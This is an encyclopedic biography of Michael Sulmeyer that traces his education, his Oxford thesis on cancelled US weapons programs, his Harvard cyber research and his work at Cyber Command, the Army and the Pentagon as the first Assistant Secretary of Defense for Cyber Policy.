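# Michael Sulmeyer: from Oxford and Pentagon cyber policy to Assistant Secretary of Defense

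## Education, the Oxford thesis and the first Pentagon posts

Michael Sulmeyer is an American lawyer and political scientist who in August 2024 became the first Assistant Secretary of Defense for Cyber Policy, a Senate-confirmed civilian post. Before that, he worked at the Pentagon under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, directed a research project at Harvard, and advised the head of US Cyber Command, the White House and the Army. He is now Professor of the Practice at Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service, according to the university's *Michael Sulmeyer*.

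His official biography, the Department of Defense's *Michael Sulmeyer*, lists most of his posts without dates, so the dates below come from other sources. SecurityWeek's *White House nominates first assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy* dates the Army post from March 2022. The Senate confirmed him as assistant secretary on August 1, 2024 (IT Brew, 2024), and his term began on August 6 (Department of Defense, 2024). According to Wikipedia's *Assistant Secretary of Defense for Cyber Policy*, it ended on January 20, 2025, the day the administration changed.

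| Post | Years |
|---|---|
| Special assistant to the under secretary of defense for policy | in post in December 2003 |
| Cyber policy office, Office of the Secretary of Defense; later Director for Plans and Operations | from 2012 |
| Director, Cybersecurity Project, Belfer Center, Harvard Kennedy School | from 2015 |
| Senior adviser to the commander, US Cyber Command | between 2015 and 2022 |
| Special assistant to the president and senior director for cyber policy, National Security Council | between 2015 and 2022 |
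| Director of rapid vulnerability review for the deputy secretary of defense | undated |
| Senior fellow, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | undated |
| Principal cyber adviser to the secretary of the Army | March 2022 to August 2024 |
| Assistant Secretary of Defense for Cyber Policy and principal cyber adviser to the secretary of defense | August 2024 to January 2025 |
| Professor of the Practice, Georgetown | current |

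Most of the government jobs in the table were in or around two institutions. One is the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the civilian staff through which the defense secretary sets policy and supervises the armed forces. Sulmeyer's first and last government jobs were in its policy branch. In 2003 he was a special assistant to the under secretary for policy, and in 2024 he was an assistant secretary reporting to the under secretary for policy.

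US Cyber Command draws more than 6,000 people from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps to carry out its own missions. Sulmeyer described those missions in November 2024 in an interview with the law professor Mark Lemley, published as Stanford Law School's *Navigating the Digital Battlefield with Michael Sulmeyer*. The command defends the military's networks and data, supports the regional commands that run US operations around the world, and defends the country against significant cyberattacks. This last mission is limited because the Defense Department's authority lies mostly abroad. At home, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a civilian body, manages the government's relations with the operators of critical infrastructure, and Cyber Command helps by passing on what it learns overseas.

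The command dates from about 2010. It has its own budget and authority to buy equipment, which most commands of its kind lack. Its commander plans cyber missions, provides cyber forces to other commands and oversees their joint training. A later commander described these duties in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Timothy D. Haugh, USAF* (2023). The commander also directs the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Officials call this arrangement the dual hat, and it was still in place in January 2026, when a nominee described it in written answers to the committee.

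### Stanford, London and Oxford

As a teenager in Santa Barbara in the mid-1990s, Sulmeyer ran The Summit, a bulletin board system that people dialed into from their computers. He needed a second phone line for it, he recalled in his *Opening Statement for Michael Sulmeyer* (2024) to the Senate. He earned a bachelor's degree in political science from Stanford in 2002.

In December 2003, when he was 23 and working at the Pentagon, he won a Marshall Scholarship, which pays for American graduates to study at a British university, typically for two years. According to Stanford News Service's *Five students selected as Marshall scholars* (2003), he had deferred a place on a war studies doctorate at King's College London for a year to take the Pentagon job. He said he wanted to understand military history better.

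The Marshall Scholars Association's *Marshall Update* (2004) lists Sulmeyer in the class of 2004, reading war studies at King's. He took a master's degree there, but his doctorate, in politics, is from Oxford. Harvard Kennedy School's *Dr. Michael Sulmeyer* says he earned the doctorate as a Marshall Scholar, while the Association of Marshall Scholars' *Michael Sulmeyer* links the scholarship only to King's. Both could be right if the award also covered part of his time at Oxford. None of these biographies gives a year for the master's degree or explains why he changed his plans and moved to Oxford.

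Sulmeyer received his Oxford doctorate and a Stanford law degree in 2011. An American law degree normally takes three years of full-time study, so he was probably in law school in California for part of the time he worked on his thesis.

Sulmeyer has used his law degree in policy jobs, and he told Lemley that students are wrong to assume that law school must lead to a general counsel's office. He said the degree helps a policy official have more productive conversations with the department's lawyers. "I think it makes me a better consumer of legal advice," he said, though he allowed that his lawyer friends might disagree. He had also taken several classes on corporations and deals, which had nothing to do with national security, and found them very helpful because so much of his work involved the defense industry.

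### The thesis on cancelled weapons programs

In his thesis, *Money for Nothing: Understanding the Termination of U.S. Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, Sulmeyer examined why the government sometimes cancels such programs. A major defense acquisition program is a weapons program costly enough to fall under special reporting rules in US law.

Large weapons programs are rarely canceled, and political scientists usually explain this by the "iron triangle", an alliance between a government agency, the congressional committees that fund it and the private interests that profit from the spending. In defense, a military service wants the weapon, a contractor wants the sales and members of Congress want the jobs in their districts. All of them have reasons to keep a program going and ways to help one another do it, while the taxpayers who would gain from ending it are many and unorganized. Some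 large programs are canceled anyway, and explaining those cases requires identifying what broke the alliance.

The fullest published account of Sulmeyer's argument is in the prize judges' brief comments in the University of Oxford's *Michael Sulmeyer awarded PSA Walter Bagehot Prize for best dissertation*. In their summary, cancellations happened because officials and politicians no longer believed what the military told them. The judges also described the thesis as a study of relations between the executive and the legislature, and of the role of private companies in military procurement.

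The judges did not spell out the mechanism. One plausible explanation is that civilians who decide on a weapon rely on the service that wants it, because they mostly cannot check for themselves what it will cost, when it will be ready or how well it will perform. A program can therefore continue despite a good deal of bad news, as long as the civilians believe the service when it says the trouble is temporary. Once they stop believing it, further assurances do little good, because they come from the same people. This would help explain why many programs run late and over budget without anyone cancelling them.

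It is difficult to judge the argument from such a brief summary. Neither the judges nor the examiners they quoted named the programs Sulmeyer studied, said how many there were or described his method. A loss of trust in the military's information is a natural explanation when civilian officials end a program that a service still wants, but it fits less easily when a service drops its own program. In that case, the service's civilian leaders may have stopped believing the officers who ran the program, or the service may have wanted the money for something else.

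The Political Studies Association, the British professional body for the discipline, gave the thesis its 2012 Walter Bagehot Prize for the best dissertation in government and public administration. The examiners had called it "original and persuasive," and the judges thought it would have practical as well as theoretical effects. Sulmeyer later told the Senate that he had studied civil-military relations in graduate school. That description fits the thesis, which is about civilians who must supervise soldiers while depending on them for the facts. He was in the same position himself in several later jobs.

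### Iraq, a think tank and arms control

Sulmeyer's first job after college was at the Pentagon, and by December 2003 he was special assistant to the under secretary of defense for policy. The week Stanford announced his scholarship, he was leaving for Iraq, nine months after the US-led invasion. He was to join a national security policy team helping to establish the new Iraqi army, as an "adviser, analyst, jack of all trades." He expected to stay about seven months, until the summer of 2004, and return in time to start at King's. It is unclear whether he stayed that long, because his later official biographies don't mention Iraq. He already planned to return to the Defense Department after his studies and continue working on defense policy.

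He also spent time at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan think tank in Washington, where by his own account he learned from civilian and military leaders. He gave the Senate no dates or job title. He mentioned CSIS after the Bush-era Pentagon and before his graduate work, though the events may not have happened in that order. CSIS's *Michael Sulmeyer* covers only his current role there as a non-resident senior adviser on intelligence, national security and technology.

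The arms control work is even harder to place. According to the Harvard Kennedy School biography, before his cyber post he worked on arms control and on maintaining strategic stability between the United States, Russia and China. Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power thinks it would gain by striking first, even in a crisis. The biography does not give an employer, title or dates. He could have done this work during his first period at the Pentagon, at CSIS, or in a later job shortly before he moved into cyber policy. The more recent Pentagon and Georgetown biographies do not mention it. The work was separate from the subject of his thesis, which dealt with how the United States buys weapons and why it sometimes stops.

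Sulmeyer must therefore have earned a master's degree, a doctorate and a law degree between 2004 and 2012, and quite possibly held both of these jobs in the same period. Only the two degrees from 2011 have firm dates.

### The new cyber policy office

Sulmeyer returned to the Pentagon in 2012, just as it was launching a new cyber policy office, according to Stanford Law School. The department had published its first cyber strategy only in 2011, declaring cyberspace a military domain like land, sea, air and space, and Cyber Command was about two years old. Sulmeyer later described the command's early personnel as "a force in waiting, just starting to be trained," so the new office's civilians were making policy for a force that the services were still assembling. The idea that the force should act against hostile hackers abroad before they reached American networks, which the Pentagon called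 "defend forward," came later.

Sulmeyer told the Senate that the job had rekindled the interest in technology he had before graduate school, and he told Lemley that it "opened my eyes" to how technology and national security policy affect each other.

Sulmeyer became Director for Plans and Operations for Cyber Policy. According to Harvard Kennedy School, he worked closely there with Cyber Command and the Joint Staff, the mainly military staff that supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to counter malicious cyber activity against the United States and the Defense Department. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Michael Sulmeyer* (2024), he wrote about how civilians and commanders should divide such work, though in the context of a more senior job. He thinks civilians should set clear policy goals, then make sure the commander has the money and legal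 authority to carry out missions that serve them.

For his work as director, he received a medal listed in his Harvard biography as the Secretary Medal for Exceptional Public Service. The biography does not include the year of the award, the date he became director, or the operations or adversaries he dealt with. Some of this information was presumably classified. He left for Harvard in 2015.

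## Harvard, US Cyber Command and the White House, 2015 to 2022

### The Belfer Center's Cyber Security Project

Sulmeyer directed the Cyber Security Project at the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, a research center in Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. He still held the job in September 2018, and by August 2020 he was working for the head of US Cyber Command.

The project's researchers studied hacking mainly as a problem of policy and international relations. Ben Buchanan, a postdoctoral fellow with a doctorate in war studies from King's College London, wrote several pieces with Sulmeyer. Rob Knake, who had worked on cyber policy in the Obama White House, was also a fellow, according to the White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director Announces Senior Leadership* (2022). Two more Belfer researchers, Bruce Schneier and Anne Boustead, worked with Sulmeyer and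 Buchanan on *Making Democracy Harder to Hack* (Shackelford, Schneier and colleagues, 2017), a law review article about elections. It is not clear which of these people Sulmeyer hired himself.

In his 2024 written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Sulmeyer said he had built the project's team, devised a strategy for recruiting it and mentored its members' research. He said he had also persuaded administrators to pay the researchers in higher salary bands, because people who could do this kind of analysis were scarce. This is a nominee's account of his own record, but Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced him at his hearing, also singled out the Belfer team, saying Sulmeyer was proudest of his teams at Harvard and the Army, according to the committee's *To Consider the Nominations of* (2024).

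The project also held public events. Sulmeyer moderated a Harvard forum on election hacking in October 2016, which the Harvard Gazette covered. In February 2017, the project hosted a panel on Russian hacking that included David Sanger of the *New York Times*, according to Russia Matters' *Russian Cyber Operations*. Sulmeyer was a contributing editor of Lawfare, a website on law and national security, where he wrote about election security, federal cyber strategy and the Defense Department.

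### Election hacking and Russia

Sulmeyer's main publications of 2016 were two papers with Buchanan. *Hacking Chads* (Buchanan and Sulmeyer, 2016) examined how hackers could damage an American election. It came out in October, after Russian hackers had stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails. The paper distinguished attacks on voters, which try to change how people vote, from attacks on votes, which alter or discard ballots already cast.

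They then sorted the threats by a scheme that computer scientists use:

- An attack on confidentiality exposes secrets, as the Democratic leaks did.
- An attack on integrity changes data. In Virginia, auditors found in 2015 that some voting machines had the wireless password "abcde," and they were able to alter the vote data.
- An attack on availability puts a system out of use, for example by slowing the voting machines in a city where one party is strong.

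Buchanan and Sulmeyer thought it would be hard to change the result of a presidential election, because about 8,000 state and local bodies run American elections using different kinds of equipment. Making people doubt the result would be much easier. A hacker might only need to show evidence of a break-in somewhere, and a losing candidate could then treat it as a sign of wider fraud.

Their recommendations therefore aimed largely to make it possible to prove that a result was right. They wanted a paper record of every vote, security audits before elections and statistical audits afterward. In a statistical audit, officials count a random sample of paper ballots, and a closer race requires a larger sample. A large enough sample can show with high confidence that any tampering did not change the winner. They also wanted the federal government to classify election systems as critical infrastructure,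 which would help states get money and assistance.

Finally, they asked the United States to declare that it would impose costs on any state that interfered with an election's integrity. They meant this to cover attempts to tip the result or cast serious doubt on it, but not necessarily the theft of party or voter information, which they considered more or less acceptable espionage. The Russian operation of 2016 was hard to classify under this rule because it began with the theft of emails and then used them publicly. The paper also warned that deterrence would not work on everyone who might attack an election, a group that included terrorists, partisans and people seeking notoriety.

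Two months later, Buchanan and Sulmeyer (2016) dealt with the leaks more directly in *Russia and Cyber Operations*, which advised the next administration to identify the people behind such leaks and consider an unambiguous public response. The paper, written for a Carnegie Endowment task force, distinguished Russian operations that gathered information from those that held targets at risk by preparing the ability to disable them later.

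A missile can be aimed at a new target quickly, but a cyberattack tailored to one network usually needs months of preparation inside it. States that want to be able to launch such an attack therefore have to break in early. Buchanan and Sulmeyer's main example was the attack on Ukraine's power grid in December 2015, when intruders who had studied the network for months cut electricity to more than 230,000 people. The outage lasted only six hours because Ukrainian technicians could run the system by hand, which is not possible with some American systems.

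The paper recommended better defense, faster detection and stronger deterrence. For deterrence, it suggested indictments, sanctions and possibly cyber operations against targets where Russia was especially vulnerable. One idea was to manipulate the system Russia uses to monitor its own citizens' internet and telephone traffic. The paper described this as potentially very punishing and said the government should not do it lightly.

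### The turn against deterrence

By March 2018, Sulmeyer had decided that deterrence was the wrong basis for cyber policy. He set out three objections in *Why the U.S. Should Switch from Cyber-Deterrence to Playing Cyber-Offense* (Sulmeyer, 2018), an article that *Foreign Affairs* also ran as *How the U.S. Can Play Cyber-Offense*.

He argued that deterrence worked in the Cold War because the United States and the Soviet Union were each vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons, but that in cyberspace the United States has more to lose than its rivals because it is more connected. Deterrence also requires knowing what foreign leaders value and convincing them that the threat to it is real, and the superpowers often misread each other even in the Cold War. Finally, he objected that nobody can tell whether deterrence is working. If no attack comes, the threat of punishment may have prevented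 it, or the attack may have failed for another reason.

Sulmeyer wanted the government to "target capabilities, not calculations." The government could start by phoning a cloud company or internet provider and asking it to cut off a group of hackers. The group would then have to rebuild, and doing so in a hurry leads to mistakes that expose hackers to surveillance. If milder steps failed and the country's defense was at stake, American operators could erase the hackers' computers and disable their accounts on a large scale. He still supported indictments and sanctions, but now as ways to make hacking harder rather than to deter it.

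His policy depended less on guesses about foreign leaders, which is an advantage. But two of his objections to deterrence are also problems for offense. If the United States is more exposed than its rivals, it also has more to lose when they retaliate. Success is also hard to measure, because an operator can see that a server has gone down, but it is much harder to know whether this prevented an attack or only delayed it.

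In the article, Sulmeyer also wanted the government to work with large technology companies to make secure settings the default for ordinary users. That autumn, he and Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense for policy, rejected the common comparison of cyberspace to the open sea in *Battlefield Internet* (Flournoy and Sulmeyer, 2018). Companies own much of the internet's equipment and states claim jurisdiction over it, so what governments do affects businesses, and what businesses do affects governments.

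### Artificial intelligence for defense

Sulmeyer wrote *Beyond Killer Robots* (Sulmeyer and Dura, 2018) with Kathryn Dura, a recent graduate working at a Washington think tank. The article begins with a week that one of them had spent in China, where many Chinese participants in a discussion of future war thought of military artificial intelligence almost entirely as armed robots. Sulmeyer and Dura thought its biggest effects might be less visible. They focused on defense, where they expected AI to help defenders catch up with attackers.

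They had two uses for AI in mind. Defenders often do not know everything that is connected to their own network, and a patient attacker can come to know it better than they do. AI could keep track of the devices, notice unusual changes and correct bad settings. It could also check source code. Programmers reuse large amounts of code that other people wrote, and no one has much reason to pay for auditing it. A model trained on suitable examples could search that code for flaws, including in products already on sale. They still expected humans to confirm the errors and choose the fixes.

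Sulmeyer and Dura cited as evidence a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in which competing programs found and repaired software flaws without human help. The repairs took seconds instead of the usual days. In 2017 the Pentagon gave the winning system's developer a contract. Sulmeyer and Dura therefore thought the main obstacle was the government's slowness in buying and installing existing technology. They proposed that Congress group the Defense Department's AI spending into a single budget category, partly to protect it from a procurement system that can take 30 years to deliver a fighter jet. Sulmeyer knew that system well from his thesis on cancelled weapons programs.

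### Cyber Command and "defend forward"

Sulmeyer's next known government job was senior adviser to General Paul Nakasone, who led both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency. In August 2020 they published *How to Compete in Cyberspace*, an account of how the command had changed in its first decade. In it they explained two terms that the Pentagon had introduced and that many readers confused.

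The Defense Department adopted the policy of "defend forward" in its 2018 cyber strategy. Under this policy, the US military operates outside its own networks to find and disrupt hostile cyber activity before it reaches American ones. Cyber Command carries out the policy through a doctrine called "persistent engagement", which means contesting adversaries continually because a single operation is unlikely to defeat them.

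Suppose a foreign group is preparing to break into American power companies from servers it rents in a third country. Under passive defense, the companies update their software and watch their networks. Under deterrence by threat of retaliation, Washington warns the government behind the group that an attack will bring sanctions or worse, and hopes its leaders will call the group off. To defend forward, Cyber Command could find the group's malicious software abroad and publish it so that antivirus programs recognize it, or it could disrupt the servers. This can work even if the foreign leaders don't fear punishment. But the group can write new software and rent new servers, so the command has to keep repeating these operations.

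Cyber Command combined defending forward with work on the military's own networks. Nakasone and Sulmeyer wrote that 68 teams were searching those networks for intruders. The command was also adopting "zero trust," an approach in which defenders treat every computer and connection as potentially hostile, so that an intruder who compromises one machine does not gain access to the rest.

The operation they described most fully took place in Montenegro, which joined NATO in 2017 and then faced growing harassment from Russia. In early October 2019, at the government's invitation, a Cyber Command team flew to the capital, Podgorica, to investigate signs that hackers had entered government networks. The team searched alongside Montenegrin staff and also hoped to learn things that would help protect the 2020 US election. The command calls this kind of invited search a "hunt forward" mission. Afterward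 it works with other agencies to disclose what the team found, so that the government can protect important networks and antivirus companies can update their products. This makes the exposed malware less useful to hackers worldwide.

Nakasone and Sulmeyer credited such missions with the "mass inoculation of millions of systems." That figure covers many missions over several years, and they did not say what the team found in Montenegro or how much of the protection came from there. Montenegro is also the least controversial kind of case under the policy, since the host government had asked for help and the team was looking for malware. The command also conducts "cyber effects operations" to disrupt adversaries' capabilities, but Nakasone and Sulmeyer described those in much less detail.

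They also pointed to the 2018 midterm elections, when Cyber Command and the National Security Agency ran a joint task force called the Russia Small Group. It passed warnings to the Department of Homeland Security, which was protecting election systems, and to the FBI, which was countering foreign trolls on social media. They wrote that these and other efforts had disrupted a concerted attempt to undermine the vote. Joshua Rovner, a political scientist who had been a scholar-in-residence at the command, was not sure. In *More Aggressive and Less Ambitious* (2020), he pointed out that outsiders did not know what foreign governments had planned in 2018 or how hard they had tried. He also noted that the article gave no criteria for judging whether persistent engagement was working.

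It is hard to know how much of the article was Sulmeyer's. It describes a policy that the Pentagon had adopted in 2018, while he was at Harvard, and it switches at one point to the first person singular, apparently in Nakasone's voice. But Rovner noticed a change that fits Sulmeyer's earlier views. In 2018 the command had said that persistent action could influence adversaries' calculations and deter aggression. The 2020 article never uses the word "deterrence," and its stated aim is mostly to make hostile operations harder to carry out. However, it still mentions imposing costs, and in 2024 Sulmeyer told the Senate that cyber operations could contribute to deterrence.

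### The risk of escalation

The main scholarly objection to this policy is that it could turn hacking into a more serious conflict. A state that finds American operators in its networks may not be able to tell whether they are watching its hackers, spying or preparing an attack, because all of these can begin with the same kind of intrusion. It may assume the worst and respond in kind. Scholars call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel threatened. Buchanan had written a book on the problem, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, while working with Sulmeyer at Harvard.

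An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, found that cyber operations up to that time had neither caused escalation nor been especially effective at achieving decisive results. It argued that the Trump administration's more offensive policies could make escalation more likely without making the operations more effective.

Nakasone and Sulmeyer replied that the command follows international law, keeps the effects of its actions narrow and considers the risk whenever it plans an operation. They added that inaction was risky too, because Chinese espionage, Russian intimidation and North Korean theft would continue. They said "the question is how, not whether, to act." This answers anyone who wants the command to do nothing, but most critics want changes such as more restraint abroad and better defenses at home. Outsiders also have difficulty checking how the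 command considers the risk, because its plans are secret.

Rovner thought escalation was unlikely in peacetime but worried more about a crisis. Tactics that are fairly safe in ordinary times could be dangerous when two great powers are close to war, and he suggested that the command might then have to hold back. This seems the more serious form of the objection, and a lack of escalation in peacetime does little to answer it.

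The war in Ukraine offers some later evidence. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, hunt forward teams helped Ukrainians find and fix weaknesses in their networks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gen. Paul Nakasone*. Russian cyber operations then had less reported impact than many Western observers had expected. The American help is one possible reason. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace examined three decades of Russian military writing about cyber conflict for explanations.

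Ukraine is at best a partial test of whether defending forward leads to escalation. The teams were invited and did defensive work, the kind of operation least likely to provoke anyone. The case against defending forward rests more on disruptive operations inside an adversary's networks, and the public knows too little about those to say how often they happen or how the other side responds.

CSIS's *Can We Compete in Cyberspace?* praised the article but warned that good intelligence and cyber capabilities do not make up for a weak strategy. On this view, competition in cyberspace is one part of a larger contest with China and Russia, and the United States could do well in cyberspace and still lose ground overall.

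### The White House and the Rapid Vulnerability Review

In January 2021 Joe Biden's transition team named Sulmeyer senior director for cyber at the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and defense policy. The team added his name to its website without a formal announcement, according to CyberScoop's *Michael Sulmeyer, who held cyber posts under Trump and Obama*. He had already worked under Presidents Bush, Obama and Donald Trump.

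The council previously had two senior directors for cyber matters, one for defense and domestic issues and the other for offense and international ones. Biden's team also created a more senior position, deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, and gave it to Anne Neuberger. She came from the National Security Agency, where she had run the cybersecurity directorate under Nakasone. Her post outranked Sulmeyer's and covered the same subject, so he presumably reported to her, although CyberScoop did not describe the reporting line.

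He left the White House after about four months, for reasons that are not public. DefenseScoop's *Army gets new principal cyber adviser* called his time there a "brief stint" and dated his return to Fort Meade, the Maryland base where Cyber Command has its headquarters, to May 2021. He advised Nakasone again until he moved to the Army in 2022.

His fellowship at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology is harder to date. The center opened in 2019, so he cannot have held the fellowship during his first years at Harvard.

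Sulmeyer's least documented job was directing the Rapid Vulnerability Review for the deputy secretary of defense. Rounds mentioned the review when he introduced Sulmeyer to the Senate in 2024, but did not say what it had examined or found. He listed it first among Sulmeyer's earlier positions, ahead of the White House, Cyber Command and Harvard. If the list was in reverse chronological order, Sulmeyer directed the review between May 2021 and March 2022, perhaps while still advising Nakasone.

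## The Army post and the first Assistant Secretary for Cyber Policy

### Principal cyber adviser to the Army

Sulmeyer became principal cyber adviser to the secretary of the Army in the week of March 25, 2022, DefenseScoop reported. Congress had created the job in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, which required every military service to appoint such an adviser. Each adviser was to oversee how the service recruited, funded and trained its cyber forces and bought their equipment, judge whether those forces were ready, and look after the security of suppliers, networks and weapons.

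Terry Mitchell, the first person to hold the job, had built the office over about 18 months before he retired. Army Secretary Christine Wormuth said that Sulmeyer would work with the Army's intelligence and communications staffs, its chief information officer and Army Cyber Command, and give her "his independent counsel on cyber-related matters." Those organizations had reasons to describe their own programs favorably, so an adviser outside them could be useful to her. The adviser also counsels the Army's chief of staff, its top general, according to the U.S. Army's *About the Office*. Brandon Pugh now holds the post.

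Sulmeyer led the Army's effort to secure its operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as power and water systems, according to his Department of Defense biography. A hacker who cuts off a base's power or water could keep troops from leaving for a war. The Senate Armed Services Committee expected China to attack American infrastructure in a conflict to slow the mobilization and deployment of US forces. Sulmeyer had studied the problem at Harvard, where he and Buchanan wrote about the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. His biography does not give the number of bases or systems the Army protected, so the results are hard to judge.

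He also oversaw the Army's cyber red teams, which attack the Army's own systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does. He mentioned three to the committee, from the Threat Systems Management Office, Army Cyber Command and the Corps of Engineers. The Corps builds military facilities, so its team was presumably well placed to test operational technology.

The committee was concerned that nobody managed all of the Pentagon's red teams or made sure they were equally capable. The department's director of testing, who relied on them heavily, had informally become their advocate. In the 2020 defense act, Congress ordered a review of what the teams needed, and in the 2024 act it ordered a second review to check whether the department had followed the first one's advice. Sulmeyer said that, if confirmed as assistant secretary, he would consider the teams' funding when he certified cyber budgets.

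To staff his office at the Army, Sulmeyer used the special powers that some defense organizations have to recruit and keep people with scarce skills. His career had been in policy and research, so he looked for advisers with more direct experience of cyber operations. Some were enlisted soldiers and others were warrant officers, technical specialists who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers.

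The Army job also affected how he later dealt with allies. Few countries have a defense department as large as the American one, and many military relationships are between one country's army or navy and its US counterpart. He told Stanford Law School that as assistant secretary he looked for such relationships that he could extend to cyber issues.

### Why Congress created the new post

For most of the previous decade, the principal cyber adviser to the secretary of defense was also a full-time assistant secretary with a different main portfolio. *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), from the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office, records the history of those appointments, which helps explain why Congress wanted a change.

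In July 2014, while Sulmeyer was working in the Pentagon's cyber policy office, the secretary of defense gave the adviser's role to the assistant secretary for global strategic affairs. Madelyn Creedon left that post on July 23, and it stayed vacant for two months. In January 2015 the department abolished the post and moved its cyber duties to a new assistant secretary for homeland defense and global security, who was also responsible for space and for countering weapons of mass destruction. Eric Rosenbach held the new post for six months. For almost two years after that, until June 2017, it was vacant or filled by an acting official.

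Congress created a separate post in section 901 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023, which became law on December 23, 2022. The new assistant secretary would supervise the department's cyber policy and, as principal cyber adviser, counsel the secretary of defense on cyber forces and activities. "I focus on cyber issues all day, every day," Sulmeyer told Lemley in their November 2024 interview, adding that other people now handled outer space and homeland defense.

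The committee's other reason was civilian control. The US military services recruit, train and equip forces, and commands such as the one for the Pacific use them in operations. Each service has a civilian secretary who supervises it and argues for its needs. US Special Operations Command also has some of the powers of a service but has no secretary, so an assistant secretary of defense does part of that job. Congress had been giving Cyber Command similar powers and wanted a civilian to do the same for cyber forces.

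Under this model, the assistant secretary is supposed to help Cyber Command get money and people, but also to judge whether it uses them well. Much of the information for that judgment comes from the command's own officers. Sulmeyer had studied a similar difficulty in his thesis. He told the committee he would look for lessons in how the special operations command and its assistant secretary worked together.

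The two posts differ slightly in standing. The Historical Office lists the special operations assistant secretary among the department's principal staff assistants, a group of senior officials that includes the chief information officer. It lists the cyber post with the ordinary assistant secretaries, under the authority of the under secretary of defense for policy. As principal cyber adviser, Sulmeyer could advise the secretary of defense directly, but unlike a service secretary, he also answered to the under secretary.

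His responsibilities also overlapped with those of the chief information officer, the secretary's senior adviser on cybersecurity and information systems. Sulmeyer's office dealt mainly with cyber operations, the forces that carry them out and the policies that govern them, along with some electronic warfare. But he told the committee he would also take part in decisions about the security of the department's software, such as whether to require suppliers to list their products' components.

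### The two offices and the cyber budget

The assistant secretary supervises two offices. One is the office of the deputy assistant secretary for cyber policy, which Sulmeyer called the department's face to the White House and foreign partners. If the White House was considering an executive order on cybersecurity, for example, this office offered its own views, circulated the draft around the Pentagon and collected concerns. It also arranged cooperation with allied militaries.

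The other office supports the principal cyber adviser and deals mostly with matters inside the department, mainly Cyber Command's special powers over equipment and money. The adviser also reviews the services' and defense agencies' proposed cyber spending each year and certifies to the secretary of defense whether it is adequate. The Department of Defense's *Establishment of the Office of the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Cyber Policy* lists these duties, along with monitoring recruitment and making sure that war plans take cyber operations into account.

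Cyber Command's budget is an example of how these powers work together. Much of the money for equipping its forces used to be in the military services' budgets. If the command wanted a new system for its operators, it had to persuade a service to pay for it, and the service could decide to buy ships or vehicles instead. In the defense act for fiscal 2022, Congress gave the command "enhanced budget control," which allows it to plan and direct this spending itself. The change took full effect only in early 2024, when Congress passed that year's appropriations.

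General Timothy Haugh, who had succeeded Nakasone as commander, told Congress that the change put more than $2 billion under the command's control. The department gave the sum as $3 billion a year when it announced the new cyber policy office. The two figures may count different things, but neither Haugh nor the department explained how they had arrived at them. Haugh also said the change was already making accountability clearer, which would help the command develop and deploy new tools faster. But the change gave him more power, and it had been fully in place for only a short time.

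The Pentagon had asked for about $13.5 billion for cyber activities in fiscal 2024, judging by the fiscal 2025 figures in Demarest (2024), *Pentagon establishes cyber policy office as Sulmeyer awaits approval*. On either count, Cyber Command controlled less than a quarter of the total. The assistant secretary oversees how the command plans and spends its share, and certification gives him some influence over cyber operations money elsewhere in the department.

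Some of that other money pays for research. The committee worried that once Cyber Command had its own budget, the services would see less reason to fund cyber science and technology, which Congress had left to them. Sulmeyer answered that he would work with the services' own cyber advisers to identify research worth protecting and argue for it in the department's yearly budget guidance. He could not order a service to pay for it. In certification, too, the adviser gives the secretary of defense a judgment, and the secretary decides what to do about it. Sulmeyer promised to look for ways to improve the adviser's part in that process.

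### From nomination to departure

The office opened almost 15 months after the law was enacted. The Record had reported in 2023 that Sulmeyer was in contention for the job, and that year Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican who led the House subcommittee on cyber issues, said the Senate was ready to "rapidly confirm" a nominee, according to Demarest (2024), in *Biden picks Army's Sulmeyer for Pentagon cyber policy post*. But President Biden did not send the Senate a name until March 2024.

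| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 23, 2022 | The defense act creating the post becomes law |
| March 20, 2024 | The department establishes the post and its office |
| March 21, 2024 | Biden sends Sulmeyer's nomination to the Senate |
| March 29, 2024 | The department announces the office, and Ashley Manning begins running it |
| July 11, 2024 | The Senate Armed Services Committee holds its hearing |
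| July 30, 2024 | The committee approves the nomination |
| August 1, 2024 | The Senate confirms him |
| August 6, 2024 | The department announces him as assistant secretary |
| January 20, 2025 | He leaves office |

The office opened on March 20, 2024, according to the Historical Office and the department's own release. Some accounts give March 29, the day the department announced it, but Demarest also reported that the office had opened more than a week before the announcement. Manning, a career official, ran it until Sulmeyer arrived.

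The White House's *Nominations Sent to the Senate* (2024) lists Sulmeyer's post as a "New Position", while most of the other entries name the person the nominee would replace. The Armed Services Committee approved him by voice vote (The Record, *Inaugural Pentagon cyber policy chief nominee sails through Armed Services Committee*, 2024), and its chairman, Jack Reed, sent the nomination to the full Senate the same day (Congressional Record, 2024).

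Two days later John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, asked the Senate to vote on Sulmeyer without debate. No senator objected, and the Senate confirmed him without a roll call, according to the Congressional Record's *Executive Calendar* (2024). The confirmation came a little over four months after his nomination, which was not especially fast, but neither party seems to have opposed him.

The exact day he took office is less certain. The Historical Office dates his term from August 1, the day of the vote, but the Department of Defense announced him in the post on August 6. He may have been appointed on August 1 and sworn in a few days later, since the Historical Office dates some officials' terms from appointment and others' from swearing-in. Either way, he served about five and a half months.

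### His time in office

Sulmeyer inherited two offices that he told Lemley were "doing tremendous work." Amanda Dory, the acting under secretary for policy, called the organization a "newly reconfigured policy office" when he started. Some of his civil servants had worked on cyber policy for more than a decade. He had known several of his counterparts for years, including Nate Fick, the State Department's cyber ambassador, but he considered his staff's contacts in other agencies a bigger advantage than his own.

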